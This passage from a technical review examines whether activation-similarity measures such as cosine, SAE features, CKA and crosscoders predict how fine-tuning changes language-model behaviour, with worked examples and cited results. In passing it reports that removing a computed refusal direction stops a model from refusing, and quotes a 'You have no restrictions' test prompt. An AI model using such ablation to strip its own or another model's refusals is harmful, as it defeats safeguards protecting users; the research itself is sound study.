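Anisotropy is the crowding of activations into a narrow range of directions. Researchers usually measure it as the average cosine similarity between the activations of randomly chosen inputs. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), which cites Ethayarajh (2019) for the phenomenon, found averages between 0.86 and 0.99 in the layers it examined. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found that anisotropy varied considerably between models, from 0.491 in an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B to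 0.997 in the base version of Gemma-3 1B.

A few dimensions can account for much of the effect. In a speech model, *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) found one dimension whose average value was several orders of magnitude larger than the next largest in almost every layer. Such a dimension largely determines the cosine whether or not it matters for the task. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) cites Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) as concluding that raw cosine is therefore a poor measure of similarity between activations.

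Fine-tuning may also change the dominant dimensions less than the others. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) reports that this happened when GRPO followed SFT. Cosine similarity would then give the most weight to the part of the activation that training changed least.

*The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* recommends comparing any cosine similarity with a floor, which is the average similarity between activations for unrelated inputs in the same model and layer. In the worked example the floor is 0.99, so a score of 0.98 between the baseline and fine-tuned models means their activations for the same text are less alike than one model's activations for two unrelated texts are on average. In a model with a floor of 0.5, the same score would indicate a small change.

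### Large rotations with no effect on the output

A low cosine can be just as misleading. Suppose the later layers use only the first coordinate of an activation, and fine-tuning changes the activation from (1, 5) to (1, −5). The cosine between the two is −24/26, or about −0.92, but the output is the same. *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior* (2025) makes the general point that changes in directions irrelevant to the task don't affect performance.

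Later layers can also compensate for a change in earlier ones. If one layer's activations rotate by 90 degrees and the next layer's weights undo the rotation, the cosine between old and new activations can be 0 even though the answers don't change. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses this in deep linear networks, a simplified kind whose layers only multiply and add. When the weights of such a network changed at random in ways that kept its outputs exactly the same, a decoder fitted to its original activations quickly stopped working.

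The same sort of rotation can change what a network does if nothing compensates for it. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) applied rotation-like changes to activations that preserved the distance between every pair, and found that the effect on the network's function varied with its state. Whether a rotation matters depends on the layers after it, which a cosine at one layer does not measure.

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) gives a possible example in a real language model. Prasanth K trained four LoRA adapters for Gemma-2-9B on 10,000 instruction-following examples. At layer 38 of 42, the change they made to the activations had an average length of 321 to 345, but the model's outputs on test prompts were identical to the baseline model's. Prasanth K describes the adapters as undertrained, but the training loss had roughly halved, so they must have changed some output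 probabilities. The study doesn't report the raw cosine, so it can't show how large a rotation left the outputs on test prompts unchanged.

### Sparse features behind a high cosine

Chopra's study tries to find out in detail what changes a high cosine similarity can miss. It fine-tuned fresh copies of Gemma 3 1B IT, a 26-layer instruction-tuned model, using SFT on four tasks, with one copy per task. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak), solving mathematics problems (GSM8K), and calling software tools in a fixed format. Tool calling had 50 training examples, and the other tasks had 2,000 each.

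Chopra then compared the activations in two ways. One was the ordinary cosine. The other used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites an activation as a small number of active features out of a large learned dictionary. Ideally each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as programming code or an apology. Chopra kept the SAEs fixed throughout and computed the cosine between the lists of feature strengths before and after fine-tuning. At the end of training, the results with a dictionary of 262,144 features were:

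| Task | Raw cosine, layer 7 | Raw cosine, layer 22 | SAE cosine, layer 7 | SAE cosine, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The raw cosine never fell below 0.960, while the SAE cosine fell to 0.557 for MultiNLI. (Chopra's introduction gives 0.509 for the same comparison.) Chopra concludes that the stable raw activations hide a substantial change in meaning.

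*Shared Emotion Geometry* reports an anisotropy of 0.982 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 1B. If the floor at layer 22 is close to that, a raw score of 0.960 is not high. The 0.982 can't simply be subtracted from the raw scores, because it comes from different texts and possibly a different layer.

The low SAE scores are also hard to interpret, because the SAE can magnify a small difference. Chopra's SAEs set a feature to zero whenever its strength falls below a learned threshold. Suppose three features each have a threshold of 1, and their strengths go from (1.05, 1.05, 0.95) to (1.05, 0.95, 1.05). The cosine between these lists is 0.997. Applying the threshold turns them into (1.05, 1.05, 0) and (1.05, 0, 1.05), with a cosine of 0.5. The SAE also subtracts a fixed vector before it computes the features. If that vector resembles the common part of the activations, the subtraction alone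 would lower the cosine. An SAE trained on the original model may also fit the fine-tuned one poorly, in which case some of the changes are errors.

A control that adds random changes of the same size to the baseline activations and measures how far the SAE cosine falls could separate these explanations. Chopra reports no such control, and no measure of how well the SAEs fitted the models after fine-tuning. The study also doesn't report accuracy, refusal rates or any other score for the models' answers, so it shows that two internal measures disagree, but not that the SAE cosine tracks behaviour more closely.

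Chopra also moved the baseline activations along the main directions of change and looked at which features switched on or off. At layer 22, features related to code made up 40% of the selected features for MultiNLI, a task that involves no programming. Safety training had 30 selected features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, which suggests that it affected early layers more. However, the method kept ten switched features for each unusually disruptive direction, so these totals reflect only three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. This is weak evidence for Chopra's suggestion that safety training works differently from other training.

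*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) provides some of the missing checks for other models. It compares base and chat versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using SAEs trained only on the base versions. Switching from ordinary web text to chat text raised the share of variance that the SAEs failed to explain by about 5 percentage points, and switching from the base to the chat model added another 2 to 3. Poor fit was therefore a modest problem, at least for these SAEs.

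Galichin and colleagues then selected the tokens on which the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13.0% of tokens in early layers, 17.1% in middle layers and 12.7% in late ones. An average over all tokens could hide this minority. On these tokens, between 10% and 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. Each SAE keeps exactly 100 features active, so the two models shared roughly 18 to 67. They call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features become active rather than creating new ones. Because they selected only low-cosine tokens, the result doesn't show that features also change where the cosine stays high.

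Their case study of refusal does connect features to behaviour. They computed a refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B by subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. Earlier research had found that removing a direction computed this way stops a model from refusing, and adding it causes refusals. They then tried to rebuild the direction from the 64 SAE features that responded most strongly to harmful instructions, choosing the features once from the chat model's activations and once from the base model's.

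| | Features chosen from chat model | Features chosen from base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful prompts after removal | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless prompts after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

Before any removal, all of the chat model's answers to the harmful prompts were safe. Removing the direction rebuilt from chat features was as effective as removing the original, even though the cosine similarity between the two directions was only 0.51. Only five of the 64 features appeared in both sets. Fine-tuning had changed which features responded to harmful requests, and the new ones affected refusal. The two models' prompts were formatted differently, which may explain some of the difference in features. The experiment covers only one pair of models, so it can't show whether more feature drift accompanies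 a larger change in refusal.

Prasanth K's results are inconclusive evidence against the idea that fine-tuning reuses old features. When the base model's SAEs were used to reconstruct only the change that LoRA made to the activations, the error was larger than the change itself at every layer tested. But those SAEs were trained on whole activations, so differences between activations were an unfamiliar kind of input. Prasanth K also did not include a comparison with two SAEs trained independently on the same base model, which might themselves learn rather different features.

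### Direct tests against behaviour

Few studies test whether activation cosine predicts what happens to a model's performance across fine-tuning runs. Nam's study is the clearest. It used two masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. It measured drift as 1 minus the cosine, averaged over layers, on 100 Wikipedia passages. The outcome was forgetting, measured as the rise in the models' loss on Wikipedia text.

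Across ten runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the correlation between drift and forgetting was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 0.99). Across ten runs with an additional objective, which trained the model to predict its own internal representation of a more heavily masked text, the correlation was 0.75 (0.23 to 0.94). The difference was not statistically significant.

This supports the claim about ranking when the training method is fixed, but not a common scale for different methods. When the models trained on GSM8K, the additional objective produced 1.28 to 3.6 times as much drift as ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the model and settings. Yet it reduced forgetting by 43% to 58% across the three tasks on which Nam measured it, so choosing the model with less drift would have meant choosing the one that forgot more. The sample is also small. Because Nam measured drift and forgetting on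 the same kind of text, the correlation is weak evidence about refusal or honesty.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison across fewer conditions. It taught Qwen2.5-1.5B thousands of invented facts about which country a place is in, then tested the model on real places. Drift is again 1 minus the cosine, measured at layer 14 on the last token of the place name. Under all three training conditions, drift rose to about 5% in the first pass through the data, as the model learned the question format. When the invented places had realistic names, drift continued to about 11% and accuracy on real places fell by about 10 percentage points. When the names were random identifiers, drift stayed near 5% and accuracy fell by about 2 points. When the names were realistic but a penalty kept the model's output probabilities close to those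 of an earlier copy, drift also stayed near 5% and the model again forgot little.

So the first 5% of drift had little to do with forgetting, but the extra 6% came with it. A cut-off would have to lie between those two levels, and it might differ for another question format or model.

The same study contains something closer to a forecast. Before any fine-tuning, it measured the cosine between the baseline model's activations for invented names and for real cities, then trained a separate copy of the model on 10,000 facts using each type of name:

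| Type of invented name | Cosine with real cities before training | Accuracy lost on real places (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The order is perfect, but it is based on only four points from one artificial task. The cosine here compares new training inputs with old knowledge inside the baseline model, rather than comparing the baseline model with the fine-tuned one. This may make it more useful, since a developer could compute it before training.

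*Control LLM* (2025) compared five ways of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 0.724 to 0.716 in the run that best preserved the hidden activations, and to 0.07 in the worst case. One run penalised low cosine similarity. The cosine stayed high, but the activations still moved in Euclidean distance, and sentences with similar meanings stayed less close together than with a penalty on squared distance. This suggests that cosine similarity is a weaker guide to what a model has retained when the model has been trained to keep it high.

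The largest comparison of fine-tuned models found a mostly negative result, but it compared the direction of activation shifts rather than their distance. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base separately on 24 behavioural traits and recorded the average shift in activations on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 cosines between pairs of shifts were positive, from 0.09 to 0.84, even though some traits were behavioural opposites. About half the length of each shift lay along an axis that all the models shared. Only one of the six groups of related traits found in the models' behaviour, empathy, also appeared in the activations more clearly than chance would predict.

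Evidence from prompting also gives little support for using cosine to predict changes in behaviour. In *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), CKA, another activation measure, tracked how much changing the instructions altered the outputs of 17 models, but CKA's correlation with cosine was only 0.03.

### Centring, whitening and the choice of layer and text

Centring, which means subtracting an average activation before computing the cosine, is the obvious way to remove a large common part. It works perfectly in the worked example, but the result depends on which average is subtracted. Suppose that fine-tuning adds the same vector of length 3 to every activation, perpendicular to both the common part and the content. Subtracting the baseline model's average from both sets of activations keeps this shift and gives a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32, while subtracting each model's own average removes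 the shift and gives a cosine of 1. Subtracting the baseline average from both is safer for predicting changes in behaviour, because a constant shift can cause the whole change, as when adding a refusal direction makes a model turn down harmless requests.

Most of the evidence for centring comes from studies that don't compare models before and after fine-tuning. For example, *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods* found that a measure which subtracts each neuron's average was better than CKA at distinguishing related from unrelated languages.

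Subtracting the floor from each score and dividing by the remaining range doesn't change the order of fine-tuned models that share a baseline, layer and floor, so it can't improve a rank correlation with behaviour. This rescaling helps only when the floors differ, for instance between layers or model families.

Whitening goes further than centring by rescaling the activations so that every direction has the same variance. This stops a few dimensions from dominating, but it also amplifies directions in which the activations hardly vary, some of which may be noise that has no effect on later layers. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a milder version, standardising each coordinate separately, and compares its scores with a floor measured on inputs with different meanings. The floor makes the scores easier to interpret, but there appears to be no test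 of whether whitening improves predictions of behaviour across fine-tuned language models.

Ciaperoni and colleagues found causal evidence that the layer matters. When they replaced the activations at one layer of a fine-tuned model with those of the baseline model, the similarity between the two models' answers rose from 0.72 to 0.83. Replacing the activations at the third layer raised it by only 0.001. Such an experiment can identify a layer where a change affects the answers, but it requires generating and comparing answers, which is much of the work that measuring distance was meant to avoid.

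The most direct evidence is that the choice of text used to measure drift matters. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) taught a model a series of tasks using one shared LoRA add-on, add-ons merged into the weights, or a memory based on short sequences of tokens. In one experiment, activation drift on generic text was 6.1% for the memory, 30.3% for the merged add-ons and 50.5% for the shared one. Yet the memory method forgot more of the earlier tasks than the merged add-ons did, with an average rise in loss of 0.69 against 0.46. Drift on each task's own inputs did track how much of that task the model forgot. To predict forgetting from drift, a developer would therefore need to know which abilities were at risk and have suitable inputs for each. Testing the abilities directly with those inputs may be almost as easy.

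## Other measures of internal change

Cosine similarity compares activations one at a time, and a large common component can keep it close to 1. Other measures compare how two models arrange a whole set of inputs, or which features they use. These avoid some of cosine's problems, but each ignores some changes that can change a model's answer.

### What the measures compare and ignore

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts from a table of activations for each model, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. The researcher subtracts each column's average. If X and Y are the resulting tables for the baseline and fine-tuned models, the simplest version, linear CKA, is

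CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent method is to list the dot products between all pairs of inputs in each model, then take the cosine between the two lists. CKA is therefore high when inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other.

Suppose four inputs have the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If fine-tuning rotates them all by 90 degrees, the cosine between each input's old and new activations is 0, but CKA is 1. If fine-tuning instead sets the second coordinate to zero, the last two inputs become indistinguishable and CKA falls to 0.71.

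CKA does not change when a model's activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled. It also does not change when fine-tuning adds the same vector, such as a refusal direction, to every activation, because CKA subtracts each model's average activation.

Directions in which the activations vary little also have hardly any effect on CKA. Suppose the activations are (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), and fine-tuning reverses the second coordinate of the last two. A model that bases its answer on the sign of that coordinate will now answer half the inputs differently, yet the CKA between the old and new activations is 0.9999. *The System Prompt Illusion* proves that, for small changes in activations, the drop in CKA is at most roughly proportional to the square of the change. A change one tenth as large therefore lowers CKA by about a hundredth as much, whereas the score of an answer can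 shift in direct proportion to the change.

Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap:

d(X, Y) = the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q

*ReSi*, the benchmark for measures that compare activations, includes several versions of this measure. Some first scale the two tables to the same overall size, and one allows only reordering of the coordinates. The usual version ignores the same rotations and constant shifts as CKA. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, the two measures had a correlation of 0.99, so replacing one with the other would have made little difference.

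Ignoring rotations makes sense for models trained from different random starting points, because their coordinates don't correspond. But a fine-tuned model inherits the baseline model's coordinates and later layers, and those layers respond to particular directions, so a rotation can change the model's answers.

A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but learns its dictionary of features from the baseline and fine-tuned models at once. A researcher can then see which features the models share and which are specific to one. Crosscoder features leave out any part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and don't show how strongly later layers respond to a feature.

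Persistent homology treats each prompt's activation as a point. It connects any two points within a certain distance of each other, then gradually increases that distance. As it does, separate groups merge, and loops form and later fill in. The barcode lists the distances at which each group or loop appears and disappears. For points at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, the first two join at a distance of 1, and the third joins them at 4. The barcode doesn't record which prompt each point represents, so it would stay the same if fine-tuning swapped the activations of harmful and harmless prompts.

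CKA, Procrustes distance and persistent homology can all show no change even when behaviour changes drastically. A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final activation with a vector stored for that token. If fine-tuning flipped the sign of every final activation and left the stored vectors alone, every score would change sign and the least likely token would become the most likely. Yet CKA would be 1, Procrustes distance would be 0 and the persistent homology barcode would be identical. Ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to do this, and cosine similarity would detect it, with a value of −1.

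### Similar outputs from different representations

A large internal distance doesn't guarantee a change in outputs either, whichever measure a developer uses. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked whether models with nearly the same output probabilities must have similar final activations. They consider models of the form

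p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where f(x) is the final activation for input x, g(y) is the vector stored for output y, and the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. This form covers ordinary classifiers and language models such as GPT-2.

Earlier researchers had proved that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities, an invertible linear transformation connects their activations. The proof requires that the activations and stored vectors don't all lie within a smaller subspace. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the result doesn't extend to nearly equal probabilities. If activations have M coordinates and there are at least M + 1 possible outputs, two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence while their activations are far from being linear transformations of each other. Language models meet the condition on outputs because they have many more tokens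 than coordinates.

With at least M + 2 outputs, the construction works as follows (a variant covers M + 1):

1. Give the stored vectors the same length, ρ, and different directions. Place each input's activation closest in angle to the vector of one output, which becomes the most likely answer.
2. Create a second model by assigning the same vectors to the outputs in a different order. Move each activation so that it keeps its length and its angle to the vector of its most likely answer.
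3. Increase ρ. Both models become more certain of the same answers, so the KL divergence approaches zero, but their activations don't move.

For instance, if the best answer's score leads the runner-up's by 0.5ρ, the runner-up is 22% as likely as the best answer when ρ is 3 and 0.01% as likely when ρ is 18. The two models may disagree about which answer comes second, but when ρ is 18 this hardly affects KL.

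Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair and compared the activations using the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when an invertible linear transformation connects them:

| Vector length ρ | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

They found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The networks' final activations had only two coordinates, so the researchers could plot them. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network, but between cars and horses in another that was trained again from scratch. The two networks had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly identical even though they performed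 similarly.

The theorem shows that two models can be far apart internally without differing much in their outputs, but not how often fine-tuning produces such a pair. Fine-tuning starts from the baseline model's arrangement of inputs, and would have to move whole groups of inputs past one another to reach a different one.

Nielsen and colleagues also define a distance between outputs that does limit the difference in activations. Their log-likelihood variance distance uses log-probabilities, so that a fall from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred million counts as a large change. A typical term in it is

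√ Varₓ[ ln p(y | x) / ψ(y) − ln p′(y | x) / ψ′(y) ]

Here p and p′ are the two models' probabilities, and Varₓ is the variance over inputs. The divisor ψ(y) is the standard deviation over inputs of the difference between ln p(y | x) and the log-probability of a fixed reference output. The distance is the largest of several such terms, some of which vary the output instead of the input. In the simulation above, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while KL fell almost to zero.

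If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the final activations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of coordinates. A dissimilarity of 0 means that the activations match up to a certain kind of linear transformation, and 1 means that they have no linear relation. The bound is therefore informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for two coordinates, but the CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart. For 4,096 coordinates, as in many language models, it is about 0.00012. The calculation also needs the log-probabilities of nearly every possible output, including those the model almost never gives, so two models can be far apart by this measure even if they agree on every answer a tester is likely to see.

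### Changes in how a model uses its representations

Behaviour can also change when the activations at the measured layer stay the same. Suppose a layer produces the activation (2, 1), and the next layer multiplies the first coordinate by 1 to get a score for "yes". If fine-tuning changes that weight to −1, the score goes from 2 to −2. No measure of the first layer's activations would detect this change. Measuring later layers would detect it, but the result would then depend on which layers and tokens the researcher includes.

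In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) looked for changes of this kind in six open-weight baseline models with 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions. Post-training included SFT and usually further training on preferences or with RL. In one test, Laubrock asked the models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Laubrock also trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to recognise true statements from each model's activations at the end of the prompt, and compared the probe's classifications with the model's answers.

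The score, d′, measures how well the probe or the model separates true statements from false ones. It is 0 for guessing and negative if the probe or model tends to rate false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. With 748 pairs of statements, it can't exceed 4.54.

| Model | Probe, baseline | Probe, post-trained | Answers, baseline | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
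| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 4.34 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.31 | 4.54 | 3.80 |

In every baseline model, a probe could recover the truth of the statements, but four of the models made little or no correct use of this information in their answers. Post-training largely or completely fixed this. The evidence is weaker for the two Gemma models, because their baseline versions gave less than a third of their probability to the words "True" and "False".

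These results don't show that the activations stayed the same, since Laubrock trained a new probe for each version. But a probe trained on simple statements without a negation scored −1.43 on the negated statements in the Apertus baseline model and 3.05 after SFT. In OLMo 2, the score rose from −1.28 to 0.69. The information was available throughout, but its arrangement at the end of the prompt had changed.

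Laubrock's other main test, on whether a person or an AI had written a German text, shows more clearly why the choice of tokens matters. In three models, the CKA between baseline and post-trained activations was 0.97 to 0.999 on the tokens of the text. At the position where the model answers, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.99 across layers, with medians between 0.65 and 0.85. Laubrock warns that the high values are weak evidence of identical activations, because CKA is biased upwards when it compares 238 texts using about 4,000 coordinates. In the Gemma models, the activations on the text changed noticeably too.

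Laubrock swapped activations between the baseline and SFT versions of Apertus to find out which ones mattered. On summaries of textbook chapters, d′ had fallen from 0.43 to −0.04 during SFT. Giving the SFT model the baseline activations for the text at layer 16 left d′ at −0.11, while giving it those for the question and answer prompt that followed the text raised d′ to 0.41. Swaps in the other direction showed the same pattern. The baseline model stayed at 0.43 with the SFT model's text activations but fell to −0.42 with those from the later positions. CKA averaged over the text would have shown almost no change at this layer, even though the activations a few tokens later accounted for the whole difference in the answers.

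SFT also changed the early layers. Replacing just the first 8 of the Apertus baseline model's 32 layers with those of the SFT model lowered d′ from 0.43 to −0.50. By layer 16, however, the effect of these early weights on the answer lay in the positions after the text.

The representation of the text also changed sometimes. In OLMo 2, inserting the SFT model's layer 12 activations for only the statement's tokens into the baseline model transferred 82% of the improvement on negated statements. The largest share at any layer was 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. An internal measure on these tokens could therefore have detected a relevant change in OLMo 2, but a much smaller one in Apertus, although both models' answers improved greatly.

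Laubrock also fine-tuned OLMo 2 with 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 extra examples that asked who had written a news article. The extra examples had either correct or random labels. The average scores over three runs were:

| Test texts | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| News articles of the same kind | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Local newspaper articles | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | 1.39 | 0.03 |
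| Short chat messages | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Probes on the text tokens changed little during this training. The correct labels taught the models a rule that worked for news and textbooks but misled them on chat messages. The same update therefore improved some answers and worsened others, and a developer can't tell from the size of an internal change which will happen.

### Tests against outputs and behaviour

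The question remains whether these measures can at least rank models by how much their behaviour has changed. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, cited earlier for its finding on refusal, tried the most elaborate of them on actual fine-tuning runs. It used SFT with LoRA on answers people had preferred for being helpful, harmless or a mixture of both. At regular points during training, it computed barcodes from the last-token activations of 250 prompts and compared each with the previous one. Most of the reorganisation happened early in training.

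The refusal rate stayed near 2% to 3% in TinyLlama, Gemma-3-1B and Mistral-7B, the three models with no earlier instruction training. In Phi-3-mini, which was already instruction-tuned, the rate rose to between 8% and 40%, depending on the training data. The refusal test had only 60 prompts, so 2% to 3% means one or two refusals. The contrast still suggests that the change in refusal depended more on the starting model than on whether its activations reorganised. The study doesn't correlate the amount of reorganisation with the change in refusal, and four starting models would be too few to establish a ranking.

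The study also compared when activations and outputs changed, measuring output change with JSD. Across nine runs in three of the models, the barcodes changed fastest one checkpoint before the outputs did in five runs, and at the same checkpoint in four. The checkpoints were only five training steps apart, so a lead of one checkpoint would give a developer very little warning. Simpler measures, such as how far the average activation had moved, also detected the early burst of change. The barcodes kept changing for longer, but there is no evidence that this extra sensitivity helps to predict behaviour.

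*The System Prompt Illusion* has the clearest positive result, though it changed prompts rather than weights. It gave 17 instruction-tuned models 100 questions, both without a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the user's message) and with each of 20 different ones. For each model, the study calculated the share of layers in which a system prompt lowered CKA below 0.95, averaged over the prompts, and measured how much the wording of the answers differed from one system prompt to another. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.761. It fell to 0.645 when the study excluded prompts that dictated a format, which change the wording almost by definition.

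The share of layers where CKA fell below the threshold ranged from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. The score for differences in wording was 0.683 in OLMo-2-7B, compared with 0.493 in SmolLM2-1.7B, where CKA fell below the threshold in only 4.2% of layers. The study also replaced activations in the five most affected layers with those from the run without a system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the output on ten programming questions more than replacing activations in the five least affected layers did. This is evidence that CKA identified layers that influenced the answers.

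The correlation has one point per model, so it shows that models whose activations respond more to prompts also vary their wording more. It doesn't show that, within one model, prompts with a larger effect on CKA change behaviour more. Six of the 17 models are from the Qwen 2.5 family, so they are not fully independent evidence.

Safety prompts lowered CKA below the threshold in only 7.3% of layers on average, compared with 4.9% for prompts with almost no content. The pattern of CKA across layers was also nearly the same for prompts that restricted the model as for one that said "You have no restrictions" (average correlation 0.997). CKA therefore barely distinguished opposite instructions, although a linear classifier could identify the category of prompt from the activations at every layer with more than 85% accuracy.

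*ReSi*, which compares models that differ only in their random seeds, comes closer to fine-tuning. It uses ten models per dataset and tests the measures against differences in accuracy as well as in individual outputs. *From Layers to Networks* gives rank correlations for two language models fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive:

| Measure | SmolLM2, accuracy | SmolLM2, outputs | BERT, accuracy | BERT, outputs |
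|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.48 | 0.52 | −0.06 | 0.48 |
| Procrustes | 0.46 | 0.36 | −0.14 | 0.40 |
| Cosine after alignment | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Topology-based divergence | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| CKA combined across layers | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

CKA did no better than cosine on BERT's outputs, and it failed to predict differences in BERT's accuracy. In image classifiers, its correlation with accuracy differences ranged from 0.36 to −0.20. *From Layers to Networks* proposes the new measure in the last row, which did better in three of the four columns. However, the layers that worked best for accuracy differed from those that worked best for outputs, and a developer would have to choose the layers in advance.

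The SmolLM2 results are more relevant, because all its copies descend from one pretrained model. But training on different data could produce much larger differences than a new random seed does. *ReSi* also points out that when two models give different outputs, this kind of test can't show whether the difference arose in the activations or in the final classifier that uses them.

Performance on unfamiliar inputs was harder to predict. In a separate benchmark that tested BERT models on antonyms and numerical reasoning, neither CKA nor Procrustes distance had a rank correlation above 0.24 with differences in accuracy. The new measure's correlation was 0.41 on antonyms and 0.20 on numerical reasoning.

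### How model size can create a correlation

Blackwell's *The Internal–Output Decorrelation*, a researcher's post about unpublished work, describes the most direct test of a crosscoder measure on fine-tuned language models. It is also one of the smallest, with twelve LoRA experiments. They cover Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights, each fine-tuned separately on four kinds of text: Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, Seneca's letters, advertising copy and Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. Every run had 50 training steps and the same LoRA settings.

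Blackwell measured internal change with a crosscoder score called the peak cross-reconstruction ratio, and output change with the KL divergence of next-token predictions. Across all twelve experiments, the rank correlation was +0.71. Within the four 70-billion-weight models, it was −0.80:

| Training text | Internal change | Rank | Output KL | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising copy | 340.2 | 1 | 0.478 | 4 |
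| Seneca | 99.5 | 2 | 1.24 | 2 |
| Marcus Aurelius | 77.1 | 3 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Alpaca | 39.8 | 4 | 1.41 | 1 |

The rank differences are 3, 0, 0 and 3, and their squares sum to 18, so ρ = 1 − (6 · 18)/(4 · 15) = −0.80.

Blackwell attributes the positive correlation to model size, because larger models had higher values on both measures. For Marcus Aurelius, for example, the internal score rose from 12.5 to 29.3 to 77.1 as the models grew. An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that every 8-billion model scores higher than every 3-billion model on both measures, and every 70-billion model scores higher still. Suppose also that within each size, the order by output change is the exact reverse of the order by internal change, a correlation of −1. The squared differences in rank then add up to 20 for each size and 60 in total. Over all twelve models,

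ρ = 1 − (6 · 60)/(12 · 143) = +0.79

A correlation of +0.71 across models of different sizes is compatible with no relation, or even a negative one, among models of the same size. Developers nearly always compare a fine-tuned model with a baseline of the same size, so the pooled correlation is of little use to them.

The −0.80 is weak evidence too. Four models can appear in 24 different orders, and 4 of these give a correlation of −0.80 or lower. If internal and output change were unrelated, a result this negative would therefore arise by chance one time in six, and a correlation at least this strong in either direction one time in three. Leaving out either the advertising copy or Alpaca changes the correlation to −0.5. Four single runs can't support Blackwell's claim that the reversal is a phase transition at large scale and not a statistical artefact.

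The individual cases are still useful as counterexamples. The model trained on advertising copy had by far the largest internal change and the smallest output change, while the Alpaca model had the reverse. Blackwell suggests that some training texts make a model build new features, whereas Alpaca mainly changes how strongly the model uses existing ones. As evidence, Blackwell reports that moving the Alpaca model's crosscoder features back towards their baseline values partly reversed the change in outputs, while changing random features did not. Blackwell doesn't report how large the reversal was.

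The result also depends on the internal measure. CKA and the crosscoder score agreed moderately in the middle layers, with a rank correlation of 0.62, but in the late layers CKA ranked Alpaca as the most changed model and the crosscoder score ranked it as the least changed. Late-layer CKA matched the outputs on this point. Less computation remains after the late layers to undo or amplify a change, so they could plausibly track outputs better. But a developer who has already run both models on the same text to get those activations can compare the models' output probabilities with almost no extra computation.

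## Jensen-Shannon and other divergences between outputs

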